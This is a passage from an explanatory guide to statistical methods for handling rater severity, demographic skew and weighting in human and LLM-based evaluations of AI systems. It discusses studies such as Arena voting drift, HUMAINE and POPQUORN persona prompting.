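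Software estimates each rater's severity from the ratings, which it can do only if raters score some of the same texts. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per text, but add that this isn't enough if some raters score only texts that nobody else scores. Their version of the model also gave each rater a separate set of steps between scores, which shows who avoids the highest and lowest scores.

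An evaluator can then compare the average severity of older and younger raters. But the standard model assumes that each rater is equally severe towards everything, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. The standard model therefore cannot represent a group that is lenient towards system A and harsh towards system B. This pattern shows up in the residuals instead, which are the differences between the actual ratings and those the model predicted. If older raters score A 0.3 points higher than predicted and B 0.3 points lower, they favour A over B by 0.6 points more than the model predicted.

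Overall measures of fit can miss such a pattern. The residuals in Cong and colleagues' human data had almost exactly the average and spread that the model predicts, yet the quality estimates still depended on who was on the panel. Estimates from all eight people correlated at 0.41 with those from a panel of larger AI judges, while estimates from the three experts alone correlated at 0.69. Adjusting for differences in severity evidently did not make crowd workers and experts interchangeable, although the crowd workers' ratings may have been noisier.

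According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), researchers in the Rasch tradition treat poor fit as information about the raters or the rubric, and don't keep adjusting the model to make it fit. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters on each measure. That rule flags somebody even in a pool with no unusual raters, so before excluding anyone, an evaluator should read the flagged raters' work and check whether most of them belong to one demographic group.

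### Common mistakes

Treating repeated ratings by the same person as independent is probably the most common error. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the offensiveness ratings in which Pei and Jurgens had found age differences. When they added a term for the individual rater, every significant demographic effect lost significance, including the higher ratings from people aged 60–64.

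The estimates hardly changed. Raters aged 30–34 scored comments 0.28 points lower than the reference age group in both versions, but the standard error rose from 0.042 to 0.150, so the original analysis had greatly understated the uncertainty. For this comparison, about 50 ratings from one person carried as much information as four independent ones. The age difference could still be real, since the new 95% interval is mostly below zero, running from about −0.57 to +0.02.

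Combining several traits quickly produces subgroups too small to give precise averages. If raters' preferences have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% margin of error for a group's average is about 0.4 points with 30 raters, but about 2.5 points with three, which covers most of a five-point scale.

Groups can also seem to disagree because they rated different texts. Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu raters in a hate-speech dataset seemed to react differently to comments with many misspellings, slang words or foreign characters. The researchers attribute this to chance in how the comments were assigned, since more Hindu raters had received such comments and they tended to call them harmless. A text term corrects for this only if people from several groups have rated each text, which is another reason to include a shared set.

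Running many tests almost guarantees a false alarm. A test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of staying silent when there is nothing to find. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Four rater traits and five scoring criteria already make 20 tests. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so only p-values below 0.0025 count. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Prabhakaran and colleagues used, is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005 and so on in steps of 0.0025, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. If the smallest three are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03 and no later one passes, the first two count. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted findings should be false.

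It is even better to check whether a finding recurs among other raters. Maurer and colleagues randomly split 4,309 raters of online comments into two equal groups with similar demographics and analysed each group separately. Only about half of the effects found in one group also appeared in the other.

### A changing pool or changing raters

When scores drift over time, the raters may have changed their standards, or different people may now be doing the rating. Suppose 80% of a site's voters are easy-going and reject both answers 10% of the time, while the other 20% are demanding and reject both 30% of the time. The overall rejection rate is 14%. If the proportions are later reversed, the rate rises to 26%, although no voter's standards have changed. An evaluator who followed the same people would see no rise.

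In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) applied this reasoning to Arena, where voters can reject both answers by choosing "both are bad". They analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. On average, voters rejected both answers 17.1% of the time. For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

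| Comparison | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair of models | 1.71 |
| The same voter identifier, followed for at least a month | 1.90 |
| The same identifier judging the same pair more than a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each identifier's first recorded vote, by date of arrival | 1.25 |

If the mix of voters were all that had changed, the figures for the same identifier would be close to zero. But people who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, so newcomers contributed to the rise. They may have been more demanding to begin with, or they may have got used to better chatbots elsewhere, but the votes can't show which.

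The change was almost entirely in severity. In 2024, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by about 14 percentage points for the same pairs of models. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend over the whole period, give or take about 2 points. That share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes. Because it pools many pairs of models, some pairs could have moved in opposite directions.

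Raters who become more severe can still narrow the gaps between models on a leaderboard. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model when they calculate ratings. At the average vote shares, the stronger model of a pair would score about 61%, a lead of 75 Elo points. If 14% of all votes moved from naming a winner to "both are bad", the lead would shrink to 58 points, but the order would stay the same.

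The claim that individual people became harsher depends on the voter identifiers, which Arena derives from network addresses. Everyone in a household, office or university may share one address, and a person who votes at home, at work and on a phone may have three. If an easy-going student votes first and a demanding one votes later from the same address, they appear in the data as one voter who became stricter. A regular visitor whose address changes will look like a newcomer, which could make newcomers seem harsher than they are.

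The close match between 1.71 and 1.90 doesn't show that individual people became harsher. If identifiers had nothing to do with individuals, each one would be a random mixture of voters, and the rise within identifiers would still resemble the rise in the whole pool. The identifiers that lasted at least a month were only 6% of the total but cast 29% of the votes, so some of them may well have been shared networks. However, removing the most active 1% of identifiers, which should include many of the largest networks, reduced the 1.90 only to 1.83. Many people probably did become harsher, but the 1.90 doesn't measure how much the average person changed.

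Voters also wrote their own prompts, and harder questions would lead to more rejections. After adjustment for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, rejections still rose by about 1.6 points a month, and they rose by 1.3 points a month even on easy English questions. But the released log contains no prompt text, so Chen and colleagues couldn't compare verdicts on identical questions.

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by giving each rater an account and asking the same people to judge the same saved answers every few months, mixed in with new ones. For sites that can't do this, Chen and colleagues tested a substitute. They measured the monthly drift in scores for other, unchanged models and subtracted it from each model's own results, which cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This corrects for drift whether it comes from individual raters or from the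 pool.

### Auditing a study without its raw data

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* is a good study to practise an audit on. Its 115 participants rated 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 stories by five AI models, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human stories averaged 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27. The researchers conclude that people found them largely indistinguishable in quality.

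The first thing to check is the result's precision. The AI stories led by 0.11, and the published standard errors of 0.09 give that lead a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.36. The test also does not account for people rating several stories each, so the true interval is probably somewhat wider. The data are therefore consistent with equal creativity, a modest AI lead or a small human lead.

Differences in rater severity are unlikely to have favoured either human or AI stories, because the website chose stories at random and harsh raters should have received both kinds about equally often. With only 441 ratings, however, these differences do add noise to the comparison.

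About 63% of the participants had a degree, compared with 32% of US adults. By the two-group formula, the AI lead would fall to zero among US adults only if people with degrees favoured AI stories by 0.35 points more than people without degrees, which is three times the lead. Such a large effect is possible, but nothing in the study suggests it.

First language is a much more serious problem. Only eight participants (7%) were native English speakers, while 105 (91%) were native Italian speakers. If those eight gave 7% of the ratings and preferred the human stories by 0.5 points, while everyone else preferred the AI stories by 0.16, the AI stories would still lead by 0.11 overall. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how native English speakers would judge these stories.

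The participants' language also affected what they read. The website offered every story in English and Italian. The AI models translated their own stories, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro translated the human ones, so anyone who read a human story in Italian was reading an AI's wording. Gemini may have smoothed out clumsy sentences or flattened a distinctive voice, so its translations could have raised or lowered the human stories' scores. Their lower score for authenticity, which the questionnaire defined partly as a personal voice, would fit a flattened voice.

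That score is weak evidence by itself, though. Of the 11 qualities rated, only authenticity (p = 0.025) and elaboration (p = 0.005) differed significantly, both in favour of the AI stories. Neither difference remains significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for 11 tests. The method compares the smallest p-value with 0.0045, and the value for elaboration is slightly higher.

For participants who read the English versions, limited proficiency could have hidden a difference between the stories but not reversed it. If they noticed only half of that difference, a true AI lead of 0.22 would shrink to 0.11, and a true human lead would also shrink by half. A reversal would require different tastes, such as Italian speakers preferring a chatbot's plainer English.

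The mix of raters can't explain the scores from the study's AI judge, Meta's Llama 3.3, because no people produced them. The judge scored AI stories higher on all 11 qualities, which the researchers call a strong bias. For overall creativity, however, its averages were 5.00 and 4.90, and this gap of 0.10 is close to the human raters' 0.11. The scale may have hidden a larger gap, since stories could not score above 5. The evidence of bias is clearer for authenticity, where the gap was 0.55 for the judge and 0.23 for the human raters.

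The most useful result missing from the study is the gap in ratings between human and AI stories for each language version. The website recorded which version each person rated, and the researchers have published the data, so anyone could calculate this gap. If native Italian speakers favoured AI stories only in Italian, Gemini's translation would be the most likely cause, although people with better English may have been more likely to read the English versions.

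Reanalysing the data could not settle how native English speakers score human stories relative to AI stories. At the average rate, eight people would have supplied about 31 ratings, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.9 points on the gap between the two. That question would take a new group of native English speakers reading the original English texts, with about 300 independent ratings of each kind of story to detect a gap of 0.3 points reliably. If they also scored the two kinds about equally, the original raters' first language would no longer be a plausible explanation for the published finding, but if they clearly preferred the human stories, the finding would apply only to readers like the original participants.

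### A checklist for readers

- Whose judgment does the conclusion claim to represent, and does the study report the raters' age, education and first language?
- How many different people rated the texts, in total and in each group? Thousands of ratings from three people are still the opinions of three people.
- Did every group rate the same texts from the same systems, in the same language version?
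- Does the margin of error allow for several ratings by one person, and for people who prefer different systems?
- Is the claim about a comparison or a level? Severity matters little when the same raters judged every system, but it can distort a claim that a system scored 4 out of 5 or that its scores fell over time.
- How far apart would the groups have to be to overturn the result? Divide the lead by the skew. A system that wins 53% of comparisons leads an even split by 3 points, so with a skew of 30 points, a 10-point difference between two groups would be enough.
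- How many differences between groups did the researchers test, and did they correct for the number?
- Are the individual ratings public, with a code for each rater? If so, someone can check the result that the paper left out.

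## Correcting scores for a skewed pool

If the rater pool doesn't match the target population, an evaluator can change how much each rating counts. This requires reliable population figures and, for most methods, at least a few raters from every group. Weighting the ratings this way usually makes the score less precise.

### Post-stratification

Post-stratification gives every rating from the same group the same weight:

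weight = group's share of the target population ÷ group's share of the pool

In the earlier example, younger raters preferred system A in 60% of comparisons and older raters in 40%. Suppose 1,000 people cast one vote each, 800 of them under 35, but only 40% of the target population is under 35. Each younger rater's vote gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and each older rater's vote gets 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. The votes then count as 400 from younger raters and 600 from older raters, and A's share falls from 56% to 48%.

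The score is now less precise, because 200 people supply 60% of it. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² ÷ (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 500, so the weighted votes are about as informative as 500 equally weighted ones. The 95% margin grows from 3.1 to about 4.3 points, which puts A's share between 44% and 52%. The correction removes A's apparent lead but doesn't show that B wins.

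About 90% of the remaining variance comes from the older group. Another 100 older raters would cut the margin of error to 3.6 points, while another 100 younger raters would leave it at about 4.3. Even if A's share stayed at 48%, the evaluator would need about 1,540 older raters, instead of 200, to show that B leads.

Weighting can make the score less accurate when the groups barely differ. Without weights, the skew moves this pool's score by 0.4 times the gap between the groups. Weighting removes that error but doubles the variance. The two effects balance at a gap of about 4 points, and below that the unweighted score will typically be closer to the truth. The evaluator can estimate the gap from this pool only to within about 8 points either way, and so may not know whether weighting would help.

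It is best to choose the weights before seeing which system they favour, and to publish the raw score as well. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing, treats its weighted results only as a robustness check, because the researchers introduced the weights after the fact.

Weights also work in a Bradley-Terry ranking. The software multiplies the logarithm of each vote's probability by the vote's weight, so a vote with a weight of 3 counts like three identical votes. To get a realistic margin of error, the evaluator can draw raters at random from the pool, with replacement, keeping each rater's votes together, and recalculate the weights and the ranking each time. A few thousand repetitions show how much the ranking depends on who took part.

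### Raking

Weighting by two traits at once requires their joint shares, such as the share of the population that is both over 35 and without a degree. A census may provide these for age and education, but probably not for age and AI use. Raking needs only the separate totals for each trait. It adjusts the weights to match the totals for the first trait, then those for the second, and then returns to the first because the second adjustment has disturbed that match. These steps repeat until all the totals match.

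Suppose 40% of the target population is young and 30% has a degree. The table shows the weighted number of raters in a pool of 1,000.

| | Raters | After matching age | After matching education | Final count | Final weight per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, degree | 500 | 250 | 107 | 91 | 0.18 |
| Young, no degree | 300 | 150 | 350 | 309 | 1.03 |
| Older, degree | 150 | 450 | 193 | 209 | 1.39 |
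| Older, no degree | 50 | 150 | 350 | 391 | 7.83 |

The first step corrects the age distribution, but 70% of the weighted pool still has a degree. Matching education then raises the share of young raters to 46%, so age needs another adjustment. Repeating both adjustments a few more times brings age and education to their targets.

The effective sample size is now only 271, because 50 older people without degrees account for 39% of the score. Each of them counts as much as 43 young graduates. Survey researchers often cap such large weights, which leaves a little skew but makes the score steadier.

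Raking corrects the totals for age and for education but keeps the pool's relationship between the two. In this pool, degrees are more common among older raters, and after raking they still are (35%, against 23% of young raters). If the reverse is true of the population, the four combinations of age and education will have the wrong shares. The score will still be right if the effects of age and education add up, but it will be wrong if, say, only older people without degrees dislike system A.

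Methods more elaborate than raking may not do much better. Pew Research Center's *Weighting Online Opt In Samples* (2018) compares raking with two alternatives, using over 30,000 responses from volunteer survey panels. Matching picks the volunteers who most resemble people in a reference sample. Propensity weighting estimates how likely each kind of person is to be in the volunteer sample and gives more weight to the less likely ones.

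Pew Research Center found that average bias was one percentage point lower with raking than with matching when it needed 1,500 people and started with 2,000. Matching did better than raking only when the starting sample reached 3,500, and by 0.3 points at most. Propensity weighting never did better than raking.

The choice of traits to weight by may matter more than the weighting method. Pew Research Center cites two studies in which weighting by demographics often reduced bias only minimally and sometimes increased it. In Pew's earlier comparison of nine volunteer samples, the least biased one was weighted by internet use, party and ideology as well as demographics. For chatbot evaluations, frequency of AI use is an obvious trait to add, if a good survey has measured it in the target population. However, Pew tested survey questions with known answers, so its figures don't show how much bias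 weighting would remove from ratings of AI text.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

If the correction covers many traits, some combinations of traits will have only two or three raters, or none. Multilevel regression with post-stratification uses a statistical model to estimate how each of these small groups would score the text, then weights the estimates by the groups' shares of the population.

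t'Serstevens, Cerina and Piccillo (2024), in *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds*, used it to score the accuracy of 5,513 tweets related to the pandemic. They analysed ratings by 2,030 Americans from the survey company Lucid, each of whom rated 20 tweets on a four-point scale. That gave fewer than eight ratings per tweet, far too few to split by age, gender and party. The researchers therefore fitted one model to all the ratings, with terms for the rater's traits, the tweet's features and combinations of the two. They used it to predict how each kind of person would rate each tweet, and averaged the predictions in proportion to the population.

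The model pulls small groups towards the overall average, because a few raters can easily look unusual by chance. In a simple case,

estimate = overall average + k × (group's average − overall average)

where k is the variance between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the group's sampling variance. Suppose A wins 50% of votes overall, groups typically differ from this by 5 points, and one group gives A 60%. With 10 raters in the group, k is 0.09 and the estimate is 51%. With 100 raters it is 55%, and with 1,000 it is 59%.

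This usually improves the overall score, but it can hide a minority group's real preference. If the ten raters belong to a group that actually prefers A by 60 to 40, the estimate of 51% makes the group look almost neutral.

| Method | Population figures needed | Raters needed | What the evaluator has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | The share of every combination of traits | Preferably dozens in each combination | Raters judge like other people with the same traits |
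| Raking | The share of each category, one trait at a time | Some in each category | As above, and the effects of the traits add up or the pool has the right mix of combinations |
| Multilevel regression with post-stratification | The share of every combination of traits | Few or none in some combinations | As in the first row, and the model predicts small groups well |

### The model behind HUMAINE

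Petrova and colleagues built a related model for HUMAINE that uses pairwise votes, shrinks the differences between groups and weights one trait at a time.

The first equation adds up how much a rater's groups like system i, compared with the average:

group effect of i = age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment

If someone belongs to two groups on one trait, the model averages the two adjustments. If a trait is missing, its adjustment is zero.

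The second equation gives system i's advantage over system j for that rater:

η = (θi − θj) + (1/√3) × (group effect of i − group effect of j)

θ is a system's baseline skill, which is the same for every rater. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one.

The third equation turns the advantage into probabilities:

P(i wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(j wins) = e^−η / Z, where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν

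A larger ν means more ties. Suppose ν is 0.22, so that two equal systems tie 10% of the time, and i's baseline is 0.1 above j's. The adjustments for young raters are +0.2 for i and −0.1 for j, and the signs are reversed for the oldest raters. With no other adjustments, η is 0.27 for young raters, and they choose i 57% of the time, j 33% and a tie 10%. For the oldest raters, η is −0.07, and they choose i 42% of the time and j 48%.

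Each question that participants answered has one ν, which is the same for all ages even though older participants called more ties. As calculated earlier, a difference in ties of that size hardly affects a score.

The fourth equation shrinks the adjustments:

adjustment = (raw value − average raw value for that trait) × τ

Subtracting the average makes each adjustment measure how far a group differs from the typical group. The model initially assumes that the raw values follow a bell curve around zero, with τ setting how far apart the groups can be. Petrova and colleagues initially assumed that τ was small, with an average of 1/12, then updated it using the data. At that value, a typical adjustment turns an even match into about 52 to 48, ignoring ties. Larger differences therefore need support from many votes. All 28 systems share one τ for each trait and question, so if age groups barely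 differ on most systems, the model will understate a larger difference on one of them.

The fifth equation adjusts each system's skill to the population:

population skill of i = θi + (1/√3) × (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment)

Each average weights the groups by their population shares. In the example, if 30% of the population is young, 30% middle-aged and 40% older, i's average age adjustment is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.02, and j's is +0.01. i's advantage over j falls from 0.10 to 0.08. Petrova and colleagues call these census weights, but neither the American nor the British census covers party support, so the political shares must come from another source.

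A system's final score is its expected points against the other 27 systems, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Petrova and colleagues calculated the scores for many sets of values that fitted the votes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 95.6% of those sets.

The model's main weakness is that it only adds up the separate effects of each trait. If older Black Americans disliked a system that both older Americans and Black Americans in general liked, the model could not represent this, and weighting each trait separately could not correct for it. Fixing this would require extra terms for combinations of traits, along with each combination's share of the population, but the estimates for many combinations would then rest on very few votes for each pair of systems.

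Averaging adjustments also differs slightly from averaging votes. Suppose 20% of people choose A 95% of the time and the rest choose it 38% of the time. A gets 49% of all votes, but averaging the two groups' strengths would put it ahead with 55%. This shouldn't matter much when groups differ as little as they do in HUMAINE. The lack of a term for the individual rater probably doesn't matter much either, because the 119,890 judgments on five questions come to about 24,000 conversations, just over one per participant on average.

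### Copying ratings with PAIR

AI developers can also weight the ratings a system learns from. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this by copying ratings from under-represented groups. Suppose each tweet has six ratings from group A and three from group B, but the population is evenly split. The post-stratification weights are 0.75 and 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR adds one copy of each group B rating.

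Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 real tweets that people had labeled for whether they were offensive and whether they were hate speech. They then simulated two types of rater. Type B raters were 5 to 30 percentage points more likely than average to call a tweet offensive, and type A raters were less likely by the same amount. The researchers trained classifiers on a balanced set of ratings, two unbalanced sets and a set corrected with PAIR.

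For offensive language, copying ratings reduced calibration error to about the level seen with balanced ratings. Calibration error is the gap between the predicted probability and the share of raters who called a tweet offensive. Without copying, the error from unbalanced ratings grew as the two types of raters differed more. Accuracy on the yes-or-no label hardly changed. Lowering a prediction from 80% to 70%, for example, can improve calibration without changing the label.

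The results for hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of labels, were unstable. At some settings, the classifiers trained on unbalanced ratings were better calibrated than the one trained on balanced ratings. PAIR did help on tweets that divided the original raters fairly evenly.

The simulation also favours the method, because the weights used the trait that caused the disagreement. A developer who knows only the raters' age and education would correct only the part of the disagreement that follows those traits. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the traits it uses are related to the ratings.

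Copying ratings adds no information either. In the example, people gave nine ratings and three were copied, making 12, but the effective sample size is 8, which is lower than the original nine. Software that treats the copies as ratings from new people will report a margin of error that is too narrow.

Someone who can weight either the training data or the evaluation, but not both, should probably weight the evaluation. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) found in tests with health surveys that weighting the evaluation made a larger and more consistent difference. The benefit of weighted training was barely visible when the evaluation was unweighted.

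### What weighting cannot fix

Weighting cannot correct for a group in which nobody took part. Suppose people aged 75 and over are 7% of the target population and none of them voted. An evaluator could merge them with people aged 55–74, which assumes that the two groups judge alike. A multilevel model will also produce an estimate, which depends on the model's assumptions about age. It is safer to limit the claim to people under 75 or to calculate the possible range for the full population. If A wins 52% of votes among everyone else, its share of the full population must lie between 48% and 55%.

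Volunteers who differ from the rest of their group are a harder problem, because weighting can increase the error they cause. Suppose that older people are evenly split between A and B, but the older volunteers chose A only 40% of the time. The true score for A is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 50% = 54%. Weighting moves the score from 56%, which is 2 points too high, to 48%, which is 6 points too low.

Unmeasured traits can have the same effect. Adding AI use to the weights may solve the problem if the older volunteers differ from other older people in how much they use AI. But if they differ because they enjoy testing software, census data won't help, because a census doesn't record that.

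Weighting also assumes that the answers are accurate. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that methods for making volunteer surveys more representative depend on this, although such surveys contain a good deal of error. In the example, a careless answer from an older rater counts six times as much as one from a young rater. If 20 of the 200 raters listed as older were young people who had lied about their age and voted like other young people, A's corrected share would rise by 1.2 points.

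### One score or separate group scores

In the voting example, the group scores are more informative than the corrected total. Young raters chose A 60% of the time, give or take 3.4 points, and older raters chose it 40% of the time, give or take 6.8. The evaluator can't tell which system wins overall but has good evidence that the two groups prefer different systems.

A company that gave everyone system B would match people's preference in about 52% of comparisons. Offering A to younger customers and B to older ones would raise this to 60%. Readers whose users have a different mix of ages can weight the age groups' results to match. A school with only young users can use the 60% figure directly.

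A single corrected score makes sense when one system has to serve everybody, such as the default assistant on a government website. It also makes sense when the groups agree or are too small for reliable scores of their own. If the groups clearly prefer different systems, the evaluator should publish each group's scores, even if the final decision depends on the combined score. Each score needs its number of raters and margin of error, because readers of group rankings may otherwise mistake chance differences for real ones.

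Combining the groups always involves a choice about whose opinion counts. t'Serstevens and colleagues scored each tweet in four ways: as the sample rated it, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, with everyone in proportion to the population, and for each party alone. They then estimated who shared fake news. Democrats generally shared less than the average user, even when the two parties had equal weight. But when only Republicans' judgments defined what was fake, Republicans shared less than average. A reader who saw only one combined score would not know the result depended on this choice.

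### Language models as substitutes for missing raters

An evaluator can try to fill gaps in a pool inexpensively by prompting a language model to answer as a 70-year-old or as someone without a degree. The strongest evidence for this comes from simulations of particular people. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a project that gave a model interview transcripts from 1,052 Americans. The model predicted their survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Each simulation required an interview with the person, however, so the method can't stand in for people the evaluator never reached.

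Models given no demographic profile may still rate more like some people than others. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings from GPT-4o and Claude with those of the people in POPQUORN, the dataset of emails and Reddit comments described earlier. On a five-point scale, the models' ratings were 0.14 to 0.22 points further from Black raters' than from White raters'. For offensiveness, the distance grew by about 0.01 points with each year of a rater's age. For politeness, the models were furthest from people who had not finished high school, but that group supplied only 76 of 11,151 ratings. Gender made no significant difference. The researchers call these effects small and conclude that the models have no single default persona.

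Schäfer and colleagues also tried profiles with irrelevant details, such as a house number or a favourite colour. Some of these changed the ratings more than demographic profiles did, so a change in a model's ratings is not evidence that they reflect a group's point of view.

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested three models on four datasets and found no consistent lean toward any group of raters. The models agreed slightly more with White raters on the two POPQUORN tasks and slightly more with non-White raters on another dataset. Even the largest differences were small, with probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55. How much people disagreed about a text was a far better predictor of whether a model would agree with any one of them. However, the study put all non-White raters in one group, which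 could hide differences between Black and Asian raters, and it counted close ratings on the five-point scale as disagreement.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) is the most direct test of demographic prompting. In the study, 23 openly available models rated the politeness of emails, the offensiveness of comments and the intimacy of tweets, first without a profile and then with one such as "woman" or "Black woman". The study compared the probability that each model gave to each of the five ratings, rather than a single answer, with the distribution of the real group's ratings. The score runs from 0 to 1, and moving all of the probability one rating in the wrong direction worsens the score by 0.25.

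Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters most closely, and matched men and women equally well. Most chat-style models were closest to the youngest raters. Adding profiles to these models made almost no difference on average. Profiles slightly improved the match for White people, men, and people with high-school or college education, but worsened it for women, Black and Asian people, and people with graduate degrees. No age profile had a reliable effect. The largest loss was 0.087, for Black women's ratings of offensiveness, which is like moving about a third of the probability one step the wrong way.

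The table shows how far some groups' scores differed from the average rater's and how far those groups' profiles shifted the chat-style models' scores, converted to points on the five-point scale.

| Group and task | Real difference | Change after adding the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Women, offensiveness | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Black raters, politeness | +0.11 | +0.01 |
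| Asian raters, politeness | −0.11 | +0.12 |

Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as the average person did, but models prompted to answer as women gave higher ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile activates a stereotype. Even the improvements may be partly accidental, because the models rated emails as less polite than people did when given no profile, and most profiles happened to push the ratings up.

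The researchers also tested 11 of the models before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These untuned versions showed no such split between groups, and profiles improved the match for ten of them. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore name instruction tuning as a possible cause. But the untuned models started further from every group and overestimated how offensive comments were, so some of their gain may have come from correcting that general error.

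All three studies use POPQUORN, so they overlap more than their number suggests. Each text in the data for *LLM-as-a-Demographic* had about six ratings, so one or two people often represented a whole group. The researchers found the same main pattern when they repeated their comparisons with equal numbers of raters and with a simpler measure of accuracy. All the texts were in English and written by people, and the models were older than today's best. The results give good reason to distrust simulated groups, but they don't show how large the errors would be in a comparison of two current chatbots.

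### Too little disagreement

Simulated raters also vary too little. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which used a European survey, people's profiles accounted for about 19% of the variation in their own answers, but 70% of the variation in Gemini's simulated answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. A thousand simulated older women would therefore give much the same answer, and a margin of error based on 1,000 raters would be meaningless.

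In *AI as Respondent*, models rated descriptions of families and mostly got the direction of people's preferences right. Their ratings varied less than people's (a variance of 1.1 to 2.1, against 2.4 to 2.6) and differed too little between groups. This is consistent with the European result if answers for the same profile hardly vary, because even a small gap between profiles will then account for much of the variation.

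The housing experiment mentioned above compared simulated answers with ordinary sampling error. About 56% of the answers from Qwen, a Chinese model, would have had to change to match the human distribution, while two human samples of the same size differed by about 10%. Weighting by the make-up of the human sample did not close the gap.

Readers have good reason to check which subgroups a favourable report examined. *Missing the Margins* (2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups, and 29% of them reached positive conclusions. Nearly a third of those positive papers did not test models across several demographic categories or look at the groups within them. More than a third of all the papers did not define the population to which their findings applied.

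### Weighting simulated groups

If simulated groups are inaccurate, weighting them by population may not help. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used models to predict how people in 131 countries had answered survey questions. For each question and country, the study simulated about 32 demographic groups and combined their predictions. Weighting every group equally worked slightly better overall than weighting by population. Equal weighting reduced the error from 0.275 to 0.267 with one model and from 0.288 to 0.287 with another, where zero is a perfect match.

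Wu and colleagues found that the larger groups tended to have larger errors, so population weights gave more influence to worse predictions. The weights were also rough because the researchers had only separate totals for each trait and multiplied them together, as if age, religion and education were unrelated. If 20% of a country is over 65 and 30% has a degree, this method puts older graduates at 6% of the population, even if the true figure is 3%.

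A third method, meant to favour small groups, did about as well as equal weighting. This adds little evidence, because the two methods give nearly identical weights with so many groups. Among 32 groups, one with 10% of the population would get a weight of 2.9% and one with 1% would get 3.2%, while equal weighting would give each 3.1%.

Equal weighting did better with simulated groups only because of where the models' errors happened to fall, so the finding doesn't carry over to human raters. Weighting groups equally also measures something different from weighting them by their share of the population, and it gives tiny groups a large influence on the score. Wu and colleagues warn that equal weighting isn't a universal rule.

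### Correcting a model with a few human ratings

A safer use of language models is to let them rate everything and then measure their errors with a small human sample. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, did this separately for each group. In simplified form,

group estimate = model's average for all texts + average of (human rating − model rating) for the texts that the group rated

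If the model gives comments an average of 2.6 for offensiveness, and people over 50 rate a sample of them 0.8 points lower than the model does, the estimate for that group is 1.8.

The researchers tested this on POPQUORN. They treated the average of all their ratings from an age group as that group's true value. For offensiveness, confidence intervals based on GPT-5.2's ratings alone contained the true value in only 12% of cases with plain instructions, 13% with a demographic profile and 53% with a few examples. After the correction, the intervals contained it in 95% of cases. People over 50 were the hardest group to predict, and the demographic profile gave the largest error for them, 28 percentage points.

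Mehrotra and colleagues also tried collecting more human ratings from the groups whose ratings the model predicted worst. For offensiveness, people over 50 supplied about 26 ratings instead of 22, and the error for that group fell from 5.6 to 5.2 points. But the average error across the three age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0 points, so random sampling was better if all three groups mattered equally.

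Any skew in the human sample carries over into the corrected scores. If the people over 50 who take part are unusual for their age, the method will precisely reproduce their views. The method also needs human ratings from every group it covers. If nobody over 50 has rated a text, the evaluator can't measure how far off the model's answers are for that group.
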